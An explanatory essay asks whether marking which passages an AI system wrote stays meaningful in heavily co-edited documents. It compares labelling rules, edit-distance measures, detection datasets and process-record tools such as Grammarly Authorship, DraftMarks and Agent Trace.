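# Can disclosure of which passages AI wrote be meaningful in heavily co-edited documents?

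## What is span-level disclosure?

Span-level disclosure tells readers which spans of a document an AI system wrote or changed. A span is a continuous stretch of text, from a few words to several paragraphs. In document-level disclosure, the author instead makes one statement about AI use that covers the whole text. Both report provenance, which is where the text came from and who or what changed it.

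Span-level disclosure is simplest when someone pastes one chatbot paragraph into an essay that is otherwise their own. The author marks the paragraph, and the reader knows where it came from. But in much writing with AI, people and models rewrite each other's sentences, sometimes over many rounds. In the resulting co-edited document, a single sentence may contain wording from both.

### Levels of disclosure

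One sentence can be enough to disclose AI use for a whole document. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) declare at the end of *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* that some of them had AI help with the writing but that "no substantial parts were generated by it". A draft at the IETF, the body that standardizes internet protocols, would do something similar for web pages, with a line of metadata that covers everything the server sends back.

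Section-level disclosure is more specific. An author might state, for example, that a named chatbot drafted the literature review. The *Submission Policies* of IEEE, an engineering association, already require authors to name the AI system, identify the sections that contain AI-generated content and briefly explain how much they used the system to generate that content. AI help with editing and grammar generally falls outside the rule, though IEEE recommends disclosing it.

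For web pages, Weekly (2026) proposed a label that an author could attach to any element, so that a human-written article and the AI-generated sidebar next to it could be marked differently. The label has four values: none, AI-assisted, AI-generated and autonomous. The AI Content Disclosure Community Group at W3C, the web standards body, has been discussing such levels since 2026. W3C hosts the group but does not endorse its work.

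In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) suggests labeling each paragraph with a three-part code for how much the wording has been reworked (F0 to F4), how the text originated (G0 to G5), and how thoroughly it has been reviewed (E0 to E4). A paragraph marked F3, G0, E3 was written by a person, given some local stylistic polish, and checked in full by a person. One marked F0, G2, E0 was generated from a simple prompt and included without editing or review.

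An author could disclose AI use by sentence, shading the two sentences in a paragraph that a chatbot supplied. Disclosure can also go down to single words. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes a tool for writing with AI agents, which edit the document directly instead of returning text to paste. When an agent corrects "recieved" to "received", the tool attributes the new spelling to the proofreading request and keeps a link to the old one.

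### How people write with AI

AI-assisted writing is now the norm in some fields. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 had some help from a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT. They counted words that LLMs overuse. If *q* is the share of papers that contain a given marker word and *p* is the share expected from the trend before ChatGPT, then the share of papers with AI help is at least (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*). For the word "these" in abstracts, *q* was 0.50 and *p* was 0.33, which gives at least 25%. Counting sets of marker words over whole papers raises the estimate to 89%.

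The estimate assumes that human vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, which becomes harder to defend as people read more AI prose and pick up its habits. It also describes a whole body of papers, so it can't identify which sentences a model touched. But it does show that AI use is uneven. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of random 255-word samples from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections.

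*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Chavda, 2026), found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten of 10,000 webpages collected in July 2026. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that 51% of Americans never write with AI, down from 60% a year earlier.

A common way to write with AI is to ask for a draft and then revise it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people do this with texts in which they cared about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants supplied the details, a model wrote the draft, and they edited it. Their edits moved the style towards each person's unaided writing, but the finished texts were still closer to the model's style than to the writer's. The participants nonetheless felt that the edited texts represented them.

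Other writers start from their own draft and ask an AI system to polish it, which can mean correcting a comma or rewriting every sentence. The result is called AI-edited text, to distinguish it from AI-generated text, which the system drafted first. AI-edited text may be the more common of the two at work. Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages in a large study of ChatGPT use, and a Harvard summary of that study reports that roughly two-thirds of the writing messages asked for changes to existing text.

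A third method is to accept suggestions while typing. Bevendorff and colleagues draw on CoAuthor, a set of 1,447 recorded writing sessions in which writers could ask a model for the next sentence at any point and accept or reject it.

The author and an AI system can also take turns working on the same text. Xiao describes a paragraph that the author drafts and an AI system proofreads. The author then considers rewording it, and the AI system adds a citation and finally shortens it. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of AI-text detection written with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro, describes a similar process behind its own writing: a human question, an AI response, human judgment, AI criticism, human revision, and so on to the final manuscript.

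In 2025, PAN, a long-running series of contests in authorship analysis, asked teams to sort texts into six categories of joint human and AI authorship. The table below follows the definitions in one of the entries, *A Sentence-level AI-Generated Text Detection Approach with Fine-Tuned BERT* (Ye, Han and Cao, 2025). Each count is the sum of the training, development and test texts that Bevendorff and colleagues list.

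| Category | How the text came about | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully human-written | A person wrote it without machine help | 122,109 |
| Human-written, then machine-polished | A person wrote it and a tool refined grammar or style | 150,841 |
| Machine-written, then machine-humanized | A model wrote it and a second machine pass made it look more human | 126,603 |
| Human-initiated, then machine-continued | A person wrote the opening and a model extended it | 70,712 |
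| Deeply mixed | Human and machine parts alternate | 27,635 |
| Machine-written, then human-edited | A model wrote it and a person revised it | 4,435 |

Span labels suit some of these categories much better than others. A fully human text needs no labels, and a humanized text needs only one because it is AI output throughout. A machine-continued text has one boundary, where the person stopped and the model began. Deeply mixed texts have several, but span labels could still accurately mark the AI-written parts of many of them, because researchers made those texts by removing segments from student essays and having a model fill the gaps.

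In the polished and human-edited texts, the second writer revised what the first had written, so it may be impossible to separate the human and machine parts of a sentence. Labels for whole texts do not solve this. Ye and colleagues split the documents into sentences and gave each sentence its document's label, so a sentence that a student wrote alone counts as "deeply mixed" if it comes from a deeply mixed essay.

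The contest results support this. The top-ranked system recognized 95% of the deeply mixed texts but only 2% of those that a model wrote and a person then edited. It wrongly put more than half of these human-edited texts into one of the two categories for texts first written by a person. This is partly because the teams had only 1,368 training examples of human-edited text. Bevendorff and colleagues also call the boundary between polished and humanized text "inherently fuzzy".

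### Origin, credit and responsibility

"Who wrote this?" combines three questions: where the words came from (origin), who deserves recognition for the work (credit), and who answers for the content if it turns out to be false (responsibility). The answers can differ. With a politician's speech, an aide may have written the words, the politician answers for them, and the two might disagree about who deserves the credit.

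The questions of who wrote a text and who is responsible for it can just as easily have different answers when AI is involved. In *Who Wrote This?*, the author accepts that the essay has a mixed origin but takes sole responsibility for its claims, sources and errors, arguing that "mixed provenance need not imply mixed accountability". Journals have mostly settled responsibility the same way. Xexéo reports that publishers and research-ethics bodies agree that an AI tool cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work.

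Credit is harder to assign, since wording is only part of what a writer contributes. Xexéo points out that a person can rewrite every sentence of a chatbot's draft and still owe the structure of the argument to the chatbot. A word-by-word record would then label the text as human-written. In other cases, someone works out an argument alone and has a model put it into English, so almost every word is the model's.

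A mark on a span identifies where the text came from. Readers may also draw conclusions about credit or responsibility, but those depend on further assumptions, and much of the disagreement over AI labels comes from people making different assumptions.

### Where a label comes from

There are four possible sources for a span label:

- The author's own statement is the writer's account of which passages AI produced or changed.
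- A process record is a log of the typing, pasting, AI suggestions and revisions that produced the document.
- A detector is software that estimates from the finished text alone whether AI wrote or edited it.
- A watermark is a statistical pattern in an AI system's word choices that a holder of the key can test for.

The author's statement is the easiest of these to obtain, and most publishers rely on it, but it depends on memory. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and to write a sentence about each idea, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants saw the material again and had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

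Participants did worst when the work was mixed. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of correctly naming the source of an idea were 95% lower when the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, and 86% lower when the person had supplied the idea and the chatbot had written the sentence. People who had used the chatbot for both steps did somewhat better, presumably because they had less to tell apart. Participants also overrated their own accuracy. They were recalling single sentences after one week, while an author filling in a disclosure form may be recalling months of drafting.

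Disclosure can also fail for reasons other than honest forgetting. Ye and colleagues declare that they used no generative AI tools, yet their conclusion opens with "Here is a revised and unified paragraph that integrates your contributions", which is how a chatbot introduces an answer. Whatever the explanation, the declaration did not help anyone who wanted to know whether AI wrote that paragraph.

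### The dispute over marked passages

People who favor marking passages argue that general statements are too vague. Xexéo describes "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" as "often true but weak", since it could refer to a spelling check or to the central argument. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) argues that finer detail has a practical use, because language models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods and a reviewer who knows which words came from a model has less text to check for them. The uneven use that Holzwarth and colleagues found also supports marking passages, because a statement about a whole paper doesn't show whether AI was used for the methods or only for the discussion.

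Marking which passages AI wrote may also encourage authors to be honest, because a specific claim is easier to disprove than a vague declaration. If an author says that a model drafted only the third paragraph, a coauthor who has the earlier drafts can use them to refute the claim if it is false.

The main objection is that co-editing makes the marks meaningless. Suppose an author writes a sentence, a model shortens it, the author puts a clause back, and the model changes the verb. Whether the sentence now counts as human or AI depends on the rule for labelling spans with a mixed history, and two sensible rules can give opposite answers. Xiao argues that a simple human-or-AI label cannot show how successive rounds of proofreading, revising and rewriting shaped a passage.

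Marks that show only a passage's origin can also mislead reviewers about which passages need checking. A careful author may have checked every claim in an AI-generated paragraph and none in one they wrote themselves. Xexéo therefore records review separately from generation.

Xiao and Xexéo both want authors to mark passages in more detail rather than stop marking them. Xexéo concedes that more categories mean more decisions for the author, which lead to inconsistency, fatigue and "false precision". Whether the added detail justifies these problems depends on the purpose of disclosure.

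More detailed marks also require a more detailed editing history than most documents keep. Xiao notes that correcting a word can produce the same text as deleting it and writing a replacement from scratch. Someone with the versions from before and after the edit cannot tell which happened.

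## Does a label on a sentence still make sense after several rounds of editing?

Suppose a writer has kept every version of a document and knows who made each change. To mark the AI passages, the writer would still need a labelling rule for deciding whether a sentence that both a person and an AI system have worked on counts as human or AI.

### One sentence, four answers

A person drafts a sentence of 12 words for a report:

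> The clinic saw fewer patients in March because the bridge was closed.

An AI system polishes it, and it now has 13 words:

> Patient visits to the clinic fell in March because the bridge was closed.

The person then checks the figures and changes "fell" to "dropped by a third", which makes 16 words:

> Patient visits to the clinic dropped by a third in March because the bridge was closed.

The AI share of the final sentence depends on the rule.

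| Labelling rule | How it works | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| First author | The sentence belongs to whoever drafted it | 0% |
| Last editor | The sentence belongs to whoever changed it most recently | 0% |
| Any AI touch | The sentence counts as AI if an AI system ever changed it | 100% |
| Surviving words | Each word belongs to whoever put it there | 3/16, or 19% |

The 19% comes from "Patient visits to", which the AI system added and the person left in place.

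All four rules are defensible. The first-author rule identifies the person who made the claim, and the last-editor rule identifies whoever last had the chance to catch a mistake. A reader who worries that a model may have altered the meaning will prefer the any-touch rule. The surviving-words rule is probably closest to what people imagine when they hear that AI wrote part of a document.

The first two rules give the same result here only because the person both wrote the first version and made the last edit. If the AI system then changed "dropped" to "declined", the sentence would go from 0% to 100% AI under the last-editor rule, stay at 0% under the first-author rule, and rise to 4/16, or 25%, under the surviving-words rule.

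### Which words survived?

The surviving-words rule looks the most objective of the four, because software can apply it by comparing versions. A common tool for this is the word-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of words that one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives the edit ratio:

edit ratio = *d*(*x*, *y*) / max(|*x*|, |*y*|)

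Here *d*(*x*, *y*) is the distance between texts *x* and *y*, and |*x*| and |*y*| are their lengths in words. The ratio is 0 for identical texts and 1 when the distance is as large as it can be. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) uses this ratio as its measure of the level of AI authorship in 273,420 AI-edited texts.

In the clinic example, the polish left the last seven words alone ("in March because the bridge was closed"). The distance therefore depends on how "The clinic saw fewer patients" became "Patient visits to the clinic fell". There are two cheapest ways to get from one to the other:

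- Substitute all five words and insert a sixth, at a cost of 5 + 1 = 6.
- Insert "Patient visits to", keep "the clinic", substitute "fell" for "saw", and delete "fewer patients", at a cost of 3 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6.

Both alignments give a distance of 6 and an edit ratio of 6/13, or 0.46. In one, "the clinic" counts as kept through the polish, so the AI system supplied 3 of the 16 words in the final sentence, or 19%. In the other, "the clinic" counts as new, so the AI system supplied 5, or 31%.

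Small software settings that few readers of a disclosure would think to ask about can break the tie. If the comparison treats "The" and "the" as different words, the second alignment takes 7 edits and the answer is 31%. If it allows only insertions and deletions, each substitution counts as two edits, so the first alignment takes 11 edits, the second takes 7, and the answer is 19%.

Leaving out substitutions doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose an AI system changes "safe and effective" to "effective and safe". Using only insertions and deletions, one can keep any one of the three words and delete and reinsert the other two, and all three options take the same number of edits.

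Glodny (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge*, explains that this is a general feature of comparing texts. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, stores snapshots of files and works out the differences later. Its four methods for comparing files can give different results for the same two files. In some contrived cases, one method marks the rest of a file as changed after an edit to a single line. Glodny also points out that the shortest list of edits is often not the one that best reflects how the person worked.

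When a chatbot edits a sentence, there may be no true list of edits to recover, because it typically generates the new version from the first word to the last. If "the clinic" appears in both versions, the chatbot neither kept nor replaced those words the way a person at a keyboard would, so nothing in the text's history determines whether the original words survived.

The result also depends on which versions someone saved. Comparing the first draft of the clinic sentence with the final one gives a distance of 7, and every alignment with that distance keeps "the clinic". But without the middle version, nobody can tell which of the seven new words came from the AI system and which from the person.

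Edit distance does not measure effort either. The person's revision was the only change that required looking anything up, yet its edit ratio is 4/16, or 0.25, about half that of the polish. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI-text detection in Russian, cites research that compared such measures with the time people spent editing. Levenshtein distance correlated with editing time at 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 for a measure based on how well the text compresses.

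### The rules that researchers choose

Researchers who build test sets for AI detectors have to choose a rule for labeling mixed text. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that the field has no consistent or precise definition of the text it is trying to detect.

*A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) found two opposed assumptions about authorship in earlier work on paraphrasing. Some researchers still attributed a paraphrased text to its original author and counted a detector as failing if it could no longer identify that author. Others had language models paraphrase human writing and used the results as examples of AI text.

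Tripto and colleagues scored the same kind of classifier under both assumptions about who wrote a paraphrased article. It had to pick the author of a news article from seven candidates, a human and six language models. Before paraphrasing, the score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. After ChatGPT had paraphrased the articles once, the score was 0.26 if the original author was the right answer and 0.65 if ChatGPT was. The researchers conclude that the right answer should depend on the task.

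Two more recent datasets differ in how they label the words within a sentence. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpAI-Bench, which follows 15,722 human-written documents through eight rounds of AI revision. The first round rewrites 15% of the sentences, and the share grows until the last round covers all of them. Once a model has rewritten a sentence, every word in it counts as AI, including words the model didn't change. By this rule, all 13 words of the polished clinic sentence count as AI.

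Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HACo-Det*, object to labels of this kind. They had models paraphrase parts of 11,200 human-written texts over several turns, and a word kept its earlier label if it already appeared in the source passage in the same tense. Under this rule, only "Patient", "visits", "to" and "fell" would count as AI in the polished clinic sentence. That is 4 of 13 words, or 31%, compared with 100% under OpAI-Bench. Su and colleagues present their rule as one of many possible definitions and do not try to settle which is right.

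Even within HACo-Det, word labels and sentence labels can conflict. Su and colleagues label a paraphrased sentence as AI when they build the dataset, but they turn a detector's word-by-word output into a sentence label by majority vote. If a detector correctly labeled nine words of the polished clinic sentence as human and four as AI, the majority vote would classify the sentence as human, and the detector would be marked wrong.

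Models make all the revisions in both datasets, so neither has a label for the last step of the clinic example, in which a person corrects an AI revision of a human sentence. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) comes closer by recording two roles, a creator and an editor, which separates human text polished by AI from AI text edited by a person. But the clinic sentence has a human creator and two editors, an AI and then a person.

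Another response is to replace yes-or-no labels with scores. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, sort each word of an edited text into kept, substituted or inserted. Kept words score 0 and inserted words score 1, while a substituted word scores higher the further its meaning in context is from that of the word it replaced. For a whole text, the total amount of AI editing is

*S* = *Q* × *M*

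where *Q* is the share of words that the AI system edited and *M* is the average score of those words. Light changes to 80% of the words (*M* = 0.25) and a complete rewrite of 20% (*M* = 1) both give *S* = 0.2, so the word scores carry information that the total does not.

The scores still depend on how the method aligns the words. It matches identical runs of words first and does not let matches cross. In the clinic sentence, it would keep "the clinic" and treat "Patient" as a new word with the maximum score of 1. The obvious source of that word is the person's own "patients", but the method can't match the two because "patients" is on the other side of "the clinic".

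*Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* argues for labeling single tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, because human and AI wording can alternate within a sentence. Smaller units help when a person has inserted an AI phrase into their own sentence, but they don't help to decide who wrote a short phrase such as "the clinic".

### What no span can carry

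Some contributions, such as deletions, leave no words to label. Suppose the AI system had shortened the original clinic sentence to "The clinic saw fewer patients in March". The person wrote all seven remaining words, so the surviving-words rule would label the sentence 0% AI, even though the AI system removed the explanation. The OpAI-Bench rule would label it 100% AI.

Bao and colleagues give deleted words no label because those words have no position in the edited text. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to estimate the amount of AI editing, and one of them also does not count deletions. It is the share of phrases in the edited text that resemble phrases in the source, so a text still gets a perfect similarity score if the AI system only deleted words. The edit ratio does reflect the change, at 5/12, or 0.42, but it describes the whole comparison and can't be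 assigned to any particular word.

The text may not show what prompted an idea either. If the author's draft says only that the clinic saw fewer patients in March, a chatbot might ask whether anything had made the clinic harder to reach. The author then remembers the bridge and types the rest of the sentence. Every word is the author's, but the report might not have mentioned the bridge without the chatbot's question.

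An AI system can also change a document's structure by moving the clinic sentence from page nine to the opening summary. The words stay the same, but far more people will read them. Software may then credit the sentence to whoever moved it. Glodny notes that Git does not analyze reordering, so a moved passage shows up as a deletion in one place and an addition in another.

Choosing among drafts is just as hard to label. A person who asks for ten versions of a paragraph and keeps one has made an editorial decision, but the text is identical to what it would be if that version had come first and they had accepted it.

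Facts supplied in a prompt may matter most. The author could have typed "clinic visits down a third in March, bridge closed" and asked for a sentence. If the model returned the same 16 words as in the example, the surviving-words figure would be 100% instead of 19%, although both facts came from the author. The prompt could be treated as a first draft, but then the labelling rule would have to cover prompts too. Similarly, every sentence in the final version of each OpAI-Bench document counts as AI, even though the instructions required the models to preserve the names, numbers and factual content that people had written.

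### Editing a draft to sound like oneself

An experiment by Baumler and colleagues shows how these contributions mix in personal writing, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each participant chose six of eight kinds of text and began each one by typing at least 30 characters of detail, such as where a couple met. They wrote two texts alone and spent at least two minutes editing an OpenAI model's draft for each of the other four. The researchers recruited 100 people and analyzed 81, leaving out anyone who did not finish or never edited a draft.

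They measured style with a model that converts a text into a list of numbers, where texts by the same writer tend to get similar lists. The table gives the main results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the participant's unaided writing, after editing compared with before | 0.55 |
| Similarity to AI writing, after editing compared with before | −0.41 |
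| Edited text's similarity to the participant's unaided writing, compared with its similarity to AI writing | −1.43 |
| Similarity between different people's edited texts, compared with between their unaided texts | 1.42 |
| Participants' ratings of how well the text captured their style, edited compared with unaided | 0.01 |

The editing helped, but it left the drafts closer to AI writing and much more similar to one another than unaided texts were. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* reasonably concludes that how to judge such editing depends on which of these quantities is the target.

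Word labels would miss much of what participants contributed. In one apology letter, the AI draft explained that the writer had shouted because they felt their friend had dismissed their worries. The participant inserted "(wrongly)" before "felt". Under the surviving-words rule, the participant gets credit for only one word, even though it turns an excuse into an admission. Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts they edited.

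The opposite error is also possible. A participant who reads an AI sentence, decides it says exactly what they mean and leaves it unchanged gets no credit, just like a participant who never reads it.

Typing errors can affect the style measure. One participant added two lines that contained a typo and had no spaces after the commas, a habit that also appeared in their unaided writing. This raised the draft's similarity to their own style from 0.57 to 0.80, but with the typing errors corrected it rose only to 0.70. The researchers also had only two unaided texts per person for comparison, on different topics from the edited ones. Nobody was going to send the letters, and people might edit more carefully for a real wedding.

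### Where labels hold up

A defender of span labels could accept all of this and reply that a convention can be useful without being the only correct one. A city's population, for example, depends on where officials draw its limits, but the figure is still informative to anyone who knows where those limits are.

Wikipedia researchers have shown that such conventions can work on a very large scale. Joubert (2026), in *WPTokens*, tracks sentences through 153.6 million revisions of French Wikipedia. A sentence counts as the same one after an edit if the distance between the two versions is at most 0.5, where

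*d*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − 2*M* / (|*a*| + |*b*|)

Here *M* is the number of matching characters, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the character counts of the two versions. The polish of the clinic sentence has a distance of about 0.27, and the person's later correction about 0.13. It would therefore count as the same sentence throughout, with a record of two updates and who made them. This record gives a clear, usable history of the sentence, and no one has to decide whether the sentence is human or AI.

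Still, the details of the convention are somewhat arbitrary. Joubert has not yet calibrated the 0.5 threshold against human judgments. If an editor splits a sentence in two, the dataset records one updated sentence and one new one. If someone deletes a sentence and it is later restored, it normally gets a new identity. *TokTrack* (2017), an earlier dataset for English Wikipedia, instead keeps an identifier for each word and records when editors deleted and reinserted it. Someone who restored another person's paragraph could therefore look like its author in the newer dataset but not in *TokTrack*.

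This does little harm in a research dataset, whose users can read the documentation. A reader who sees a shaded paragraph in a report usually has no documentation and will assume a rule of their own. People also have a reason to work around a rule once something depends on the label. Under the last-editor rule, an author can get a chatbot's paragraph labeled human by changing a comma. Under the first-author rule, they can type a rough line and have the model finish it, and under the surviving-words rule, they can swap in synonyms. The any-touch rule is harder to evade, but after one AI grammar check of the whole document it could mark nearly every sentence as AI.

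Another defense is that some cases are clear even though the border between categories is vague. Some men are plainly bald, even though nobody can name the exact number of hairs that separates a bald man from one who isn't. Similarly, all four rules classify a sentence the same way if a person wrote it and no AI system touched it, or if an author pasted it from a chatbot and never changed it.

Some evidence also suggests that people share a sense of how much AI has edited a text. Thai and colleagues showed three people with extensive daily exposure to AI writing 100 human texts, each with two AI-edited versions, and asked which version had more AI editing. Excluding ties, agreement among the three annotators and either of the study's automatic measures was about 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

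But those texts had each gone through a single AI edit, so there was only one scale to judge them on. Repeated editing creates several. Suppose a chatbot drafted one sentence and a person completely reworded it, while a person drafted another and a chatbot completely reworded it. The first-author rule labels the first sentence AI and the second human, and the surviving-words rule does the reverse. With baldness, people may disagree about where it starts, but they still agree on who is balder.

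The most practical defense of sentence labels is that many documents contain whole blocks from a single source. Thai and colleagues call a text heterogeneous if each segment is attributable to a person or an AI system, as when a person writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next. They accept that labels work in such text, even on single words. They argue that no human-or-AI label on a word or sentence is adequate in homogeneous text, where both have contributed throughout, as when an AI system paraphrases a human's paragraph.

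Labels on blocks of text are stable as long as nobody rewrites the blocks. Suppose a report has thirty paragraphs written by a person and ten pasted from a chatbot, all correctly marked. The author then asks the chatbot to make the tone consistent, and it rewords every paragraph. Under the first-author rule the ten marks are still correct, but under the any-touch rule all forty paragraphs now need one. The author could keep the old marks and state that they describe the draft before the final polish. That would be accurate, but readers would not have the draft that the marks describe.

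## Can a record of the writing process show who wrote which words?

To mark AI passages in a heavily revised document, an author needs to know what each round of revision changed. A process record captures these changes as they happen, so the author doesn't have to remember them, and it keeps the intermediate versions that authors often throw away.

### From keystrokes to labels

An editor can turn a log into span labels in four steps:

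1. Whenever the text changes, the editor saves an event with the characters that someone added or removed, their position and the time.
2. It gives every new character a source. Characters that arrive one keystroke at a time count as typed, text from the clipboard counts as pasted, and a suggestion that the writer accepts counts as AI.
3. Characters keep their source when later edits move them. If the writer adds a word at the start of a paragraph, everything after it shifts to the right but keeps its label. Deleted characters disappear from the text and stay in the log.
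4. To produce the labels, software goes through the final text and joins neighboring characters with the same source into spans.

CoAuthor, the set of recorded writing sessions, brought this method into research on writing with language models. Its editor saved a timestamped event for each keystroke, cursor movement, request for suggestions and accepted suggestion, and recorded whether the writer or the model caused it. Anyone with the log can replay a whole session.

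Labels are straightforward in CoAuthor because the model only offers sentences to continue the text. An accepted sentence starts out as AI text, and any words the writer later types into it are the writer's. Labeling is harder when an AI system rewrites existing text. The table shows what a log of the clinic sentence would contain if the polished version arrived as one block.

| Event | Words typed by the person | Words from the AI system |
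|---|---|---|
| The person types the first version | 12 | 0 |
| The polished version replaces it | 0 | 13 |
| The person deletes "fell" | 0 | 12 |
| The person types "dropped by a third" | 4 | 12 |

By this count, 12 of the 16 words in the final sentence (75%) came from the AI system, compared with 19% when the saved versions were compared. The log correctly records that the AI system's sentence replaced the person's. But the count attributes "in March because the bridge was closed" to the AI system, even though the person typed those words and the polish didn't change them. Software can correct this only by comparing the two versions, and then it again has to decide whether "the clinic" was kept from the person's version.

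The result also depends on how the editor presents AI changes. If it had offered the polish as several small suggestions to accept or reject, the last seven words would have stayed in the document and still counted as typed. The tool Xiao describes works more like this.

### Grammarly Authorship

The writing assistant Grammarly makes this kind of log available to ordinary writers through a feature called Authorship. According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, it works in Google Docs, Microsoft Word and the company's own editor. In Docs and Word, writers have to turn it on and give it access to their clipboard. It can then match pasted text to its source, so a paragraph from ChatGPT gets a different label from one copied from Wikipedia. Without clipboard access, it can only label pasted text as copied from an unknown source.

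The resulting report has three parts. The first gives the percentages of typed and copied text and the time spent on the document. The second shows the full text, color-coded by source. The third replays the whole writing process, including text the writer deleted and prompts they gave to AI tools.

Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a test of Grammarly Authorship on a real blog post. The tool classified 95% of the post as human-written, made up of 92% that the author had typed directly and 3% that had spelling and grammar corrections. Another 2% came from a CBS News article that the post cited. The remaining 3%, labeled "unknown", was the opening sentence, which the author had brought in from another editor where Authorship was off.

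A log still needs a labelling rule. If a writer typed a passage and then ran it through Grammarly's "Humanizer", an AI rewriting tool, Grammarly's report used to show the result in green as "Typed by a Human", with a smaller line underneath stating that Grammarly's AI had rephrased it. The log had captured both steps correctly, but the main label was based on who wrote the passage first. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) reports that Grammarly has since changed how it presents rewritten text. The passage's history is the same under both labels, but a reader who looked only at the colors would have drawn opposite conclusions.

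### Showing the revisions to readers

Colored highlights show where text came from but very little about how it changed. Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues (2025), in *DraftMarks*, designed a display that puts the revision process inside the text, using marks that resemble traces of work on paper:

- **Masking tape** covers new content that an AI system generated. Torn tape shows where the writer inserted words, and scrunched tape shows where they deleted some.
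- **Smudges** cover text whose tone an AI system changed.
- **Eraser crumbs** open the prompt that the writer used.
- **Glue residue** shows where the writer removed an AI passage.
- **Stencil marks** show where the writer asked for AI feedback and whether they followed it.

Some of these marks record contributions that labels on individual words can't. If a chatbot's question had prompted the author to mention the bridge, a stencil mark could appear next to the sentence even though the author typed every word. Another version of the tape separates phrases the AI added from those already in the prompt, so facts the author supplied don't automatically look like the model's.

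Even a record this detailed leaves things out. DraftMarks saves a new version only when someone inserts an AI passage, removes one completely, or deletes at least ten characters from one. Deleting "fell" removes only four characters, so the person's correction to the clinic sentence would not create a new version, even though it added a figure.

Siddiqui and colleagues first showed an early version to seven teachers, seven academic reviewers and seven general readers. Each person thought aloud while assessing a text written with AI, then watched a recording of its author writing it. Teachers wanted a detailed history because it helped them see how a student was learning. The reviewers, all PhD students who had reviewed at least three papers, cared about the intellectual contribution and regarded the process marks as "extra work". General readers used the marks to judge whether a text was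 authentic and worth their time. The teachers all came from private schools with small classes, and a teacher marking 150 essays might have less patience for the details.

The main experiment compared DraftMarks with ordinary span labels. Seventy people who write or assess text professionally, such as teachers and journalists, read a 600-word essay that someone had written with ChatGPT about children's use of social media. Half saw it with DraftMarks, and the other half saw the AI-generated sentences highlighted, with the chat log alongside. Everyone then answered seven questions.

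| Measure | Highlights and chat log | DraftMarks |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers out of 7 | 2.86 | 4.29 |
| Correct on question 1, about where changes occurred | 2.9% | 51.4% |
| Correct on question 2, about the use of AI feedback | 17.1% | 40.0% |
| Correct on question 3, about the use of AI feedback | 11.4% | 48.6% |
| Confidence in their assessment, out of 7 | 5.27 | 5.81 |

The people given highlights also had a chat log and still did badly, so giving readers a fuller record does not ensure that they understand it. They were also almost as confident as the DraftMarks group. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that highlights and chat logs "created an illusion of process understanding". About a third of those in the highlights group who left comments were confused about who had written what, which highlights are supposed to make clear.

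The three questions in the table account for about three-quarters of the gap between the groups' averages. On the other four, the averages imply that readers got about 72% right with DraftMarks and 64% without it. The display helped most with the kind of information its marks were designed to show. The experiment used only one essay, and readers who could better answer questions about how someone wrote it wouldn't necessarily catch more of its mistakes.

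The final version of *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) adds a way for writers to explain their decisions, such as why they rejected a suggestion, but the researchers have not yet tested it. The final version also uses a language model to decide whether a chatbot's reply was feedback or text to paste, so a stencil mark depends on the model's judgment as well as on the log.

Other tools use writing histories mainly to help the writer. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) presents a tool that highlights AI influence in a text and shows the prompts on a timeline. Writers who tried it on a short story or article valued seeing how AI had influenced their work. *IRIS* (2026) uses document histories to help people explore and reflect on how a text developed.

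### What programmers do with AI-written lines

Software developers have the most mature system for tracing who wrote what. Git stores snapshots called commits, each with an author and a date. The command `git blame` applies the last-editor rule to a file by showing, next to each line, the last commit that changed it.

`git blame` was not designed for AI. If a programmer commits a line that an AI agent wrote, the command shows the programmer's name. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that `git blame` can show that a line changed but not whether a person, an AI system or both changed it.

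*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the AI code editor company Cursor, describes a record that tools can save for each commit. The record lists ranges of lines and labels each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. To find out who wrote line 50, software uses `git blame` to find the last commit that changed it, opens the record for that commit, and looks for the range that contains the line.

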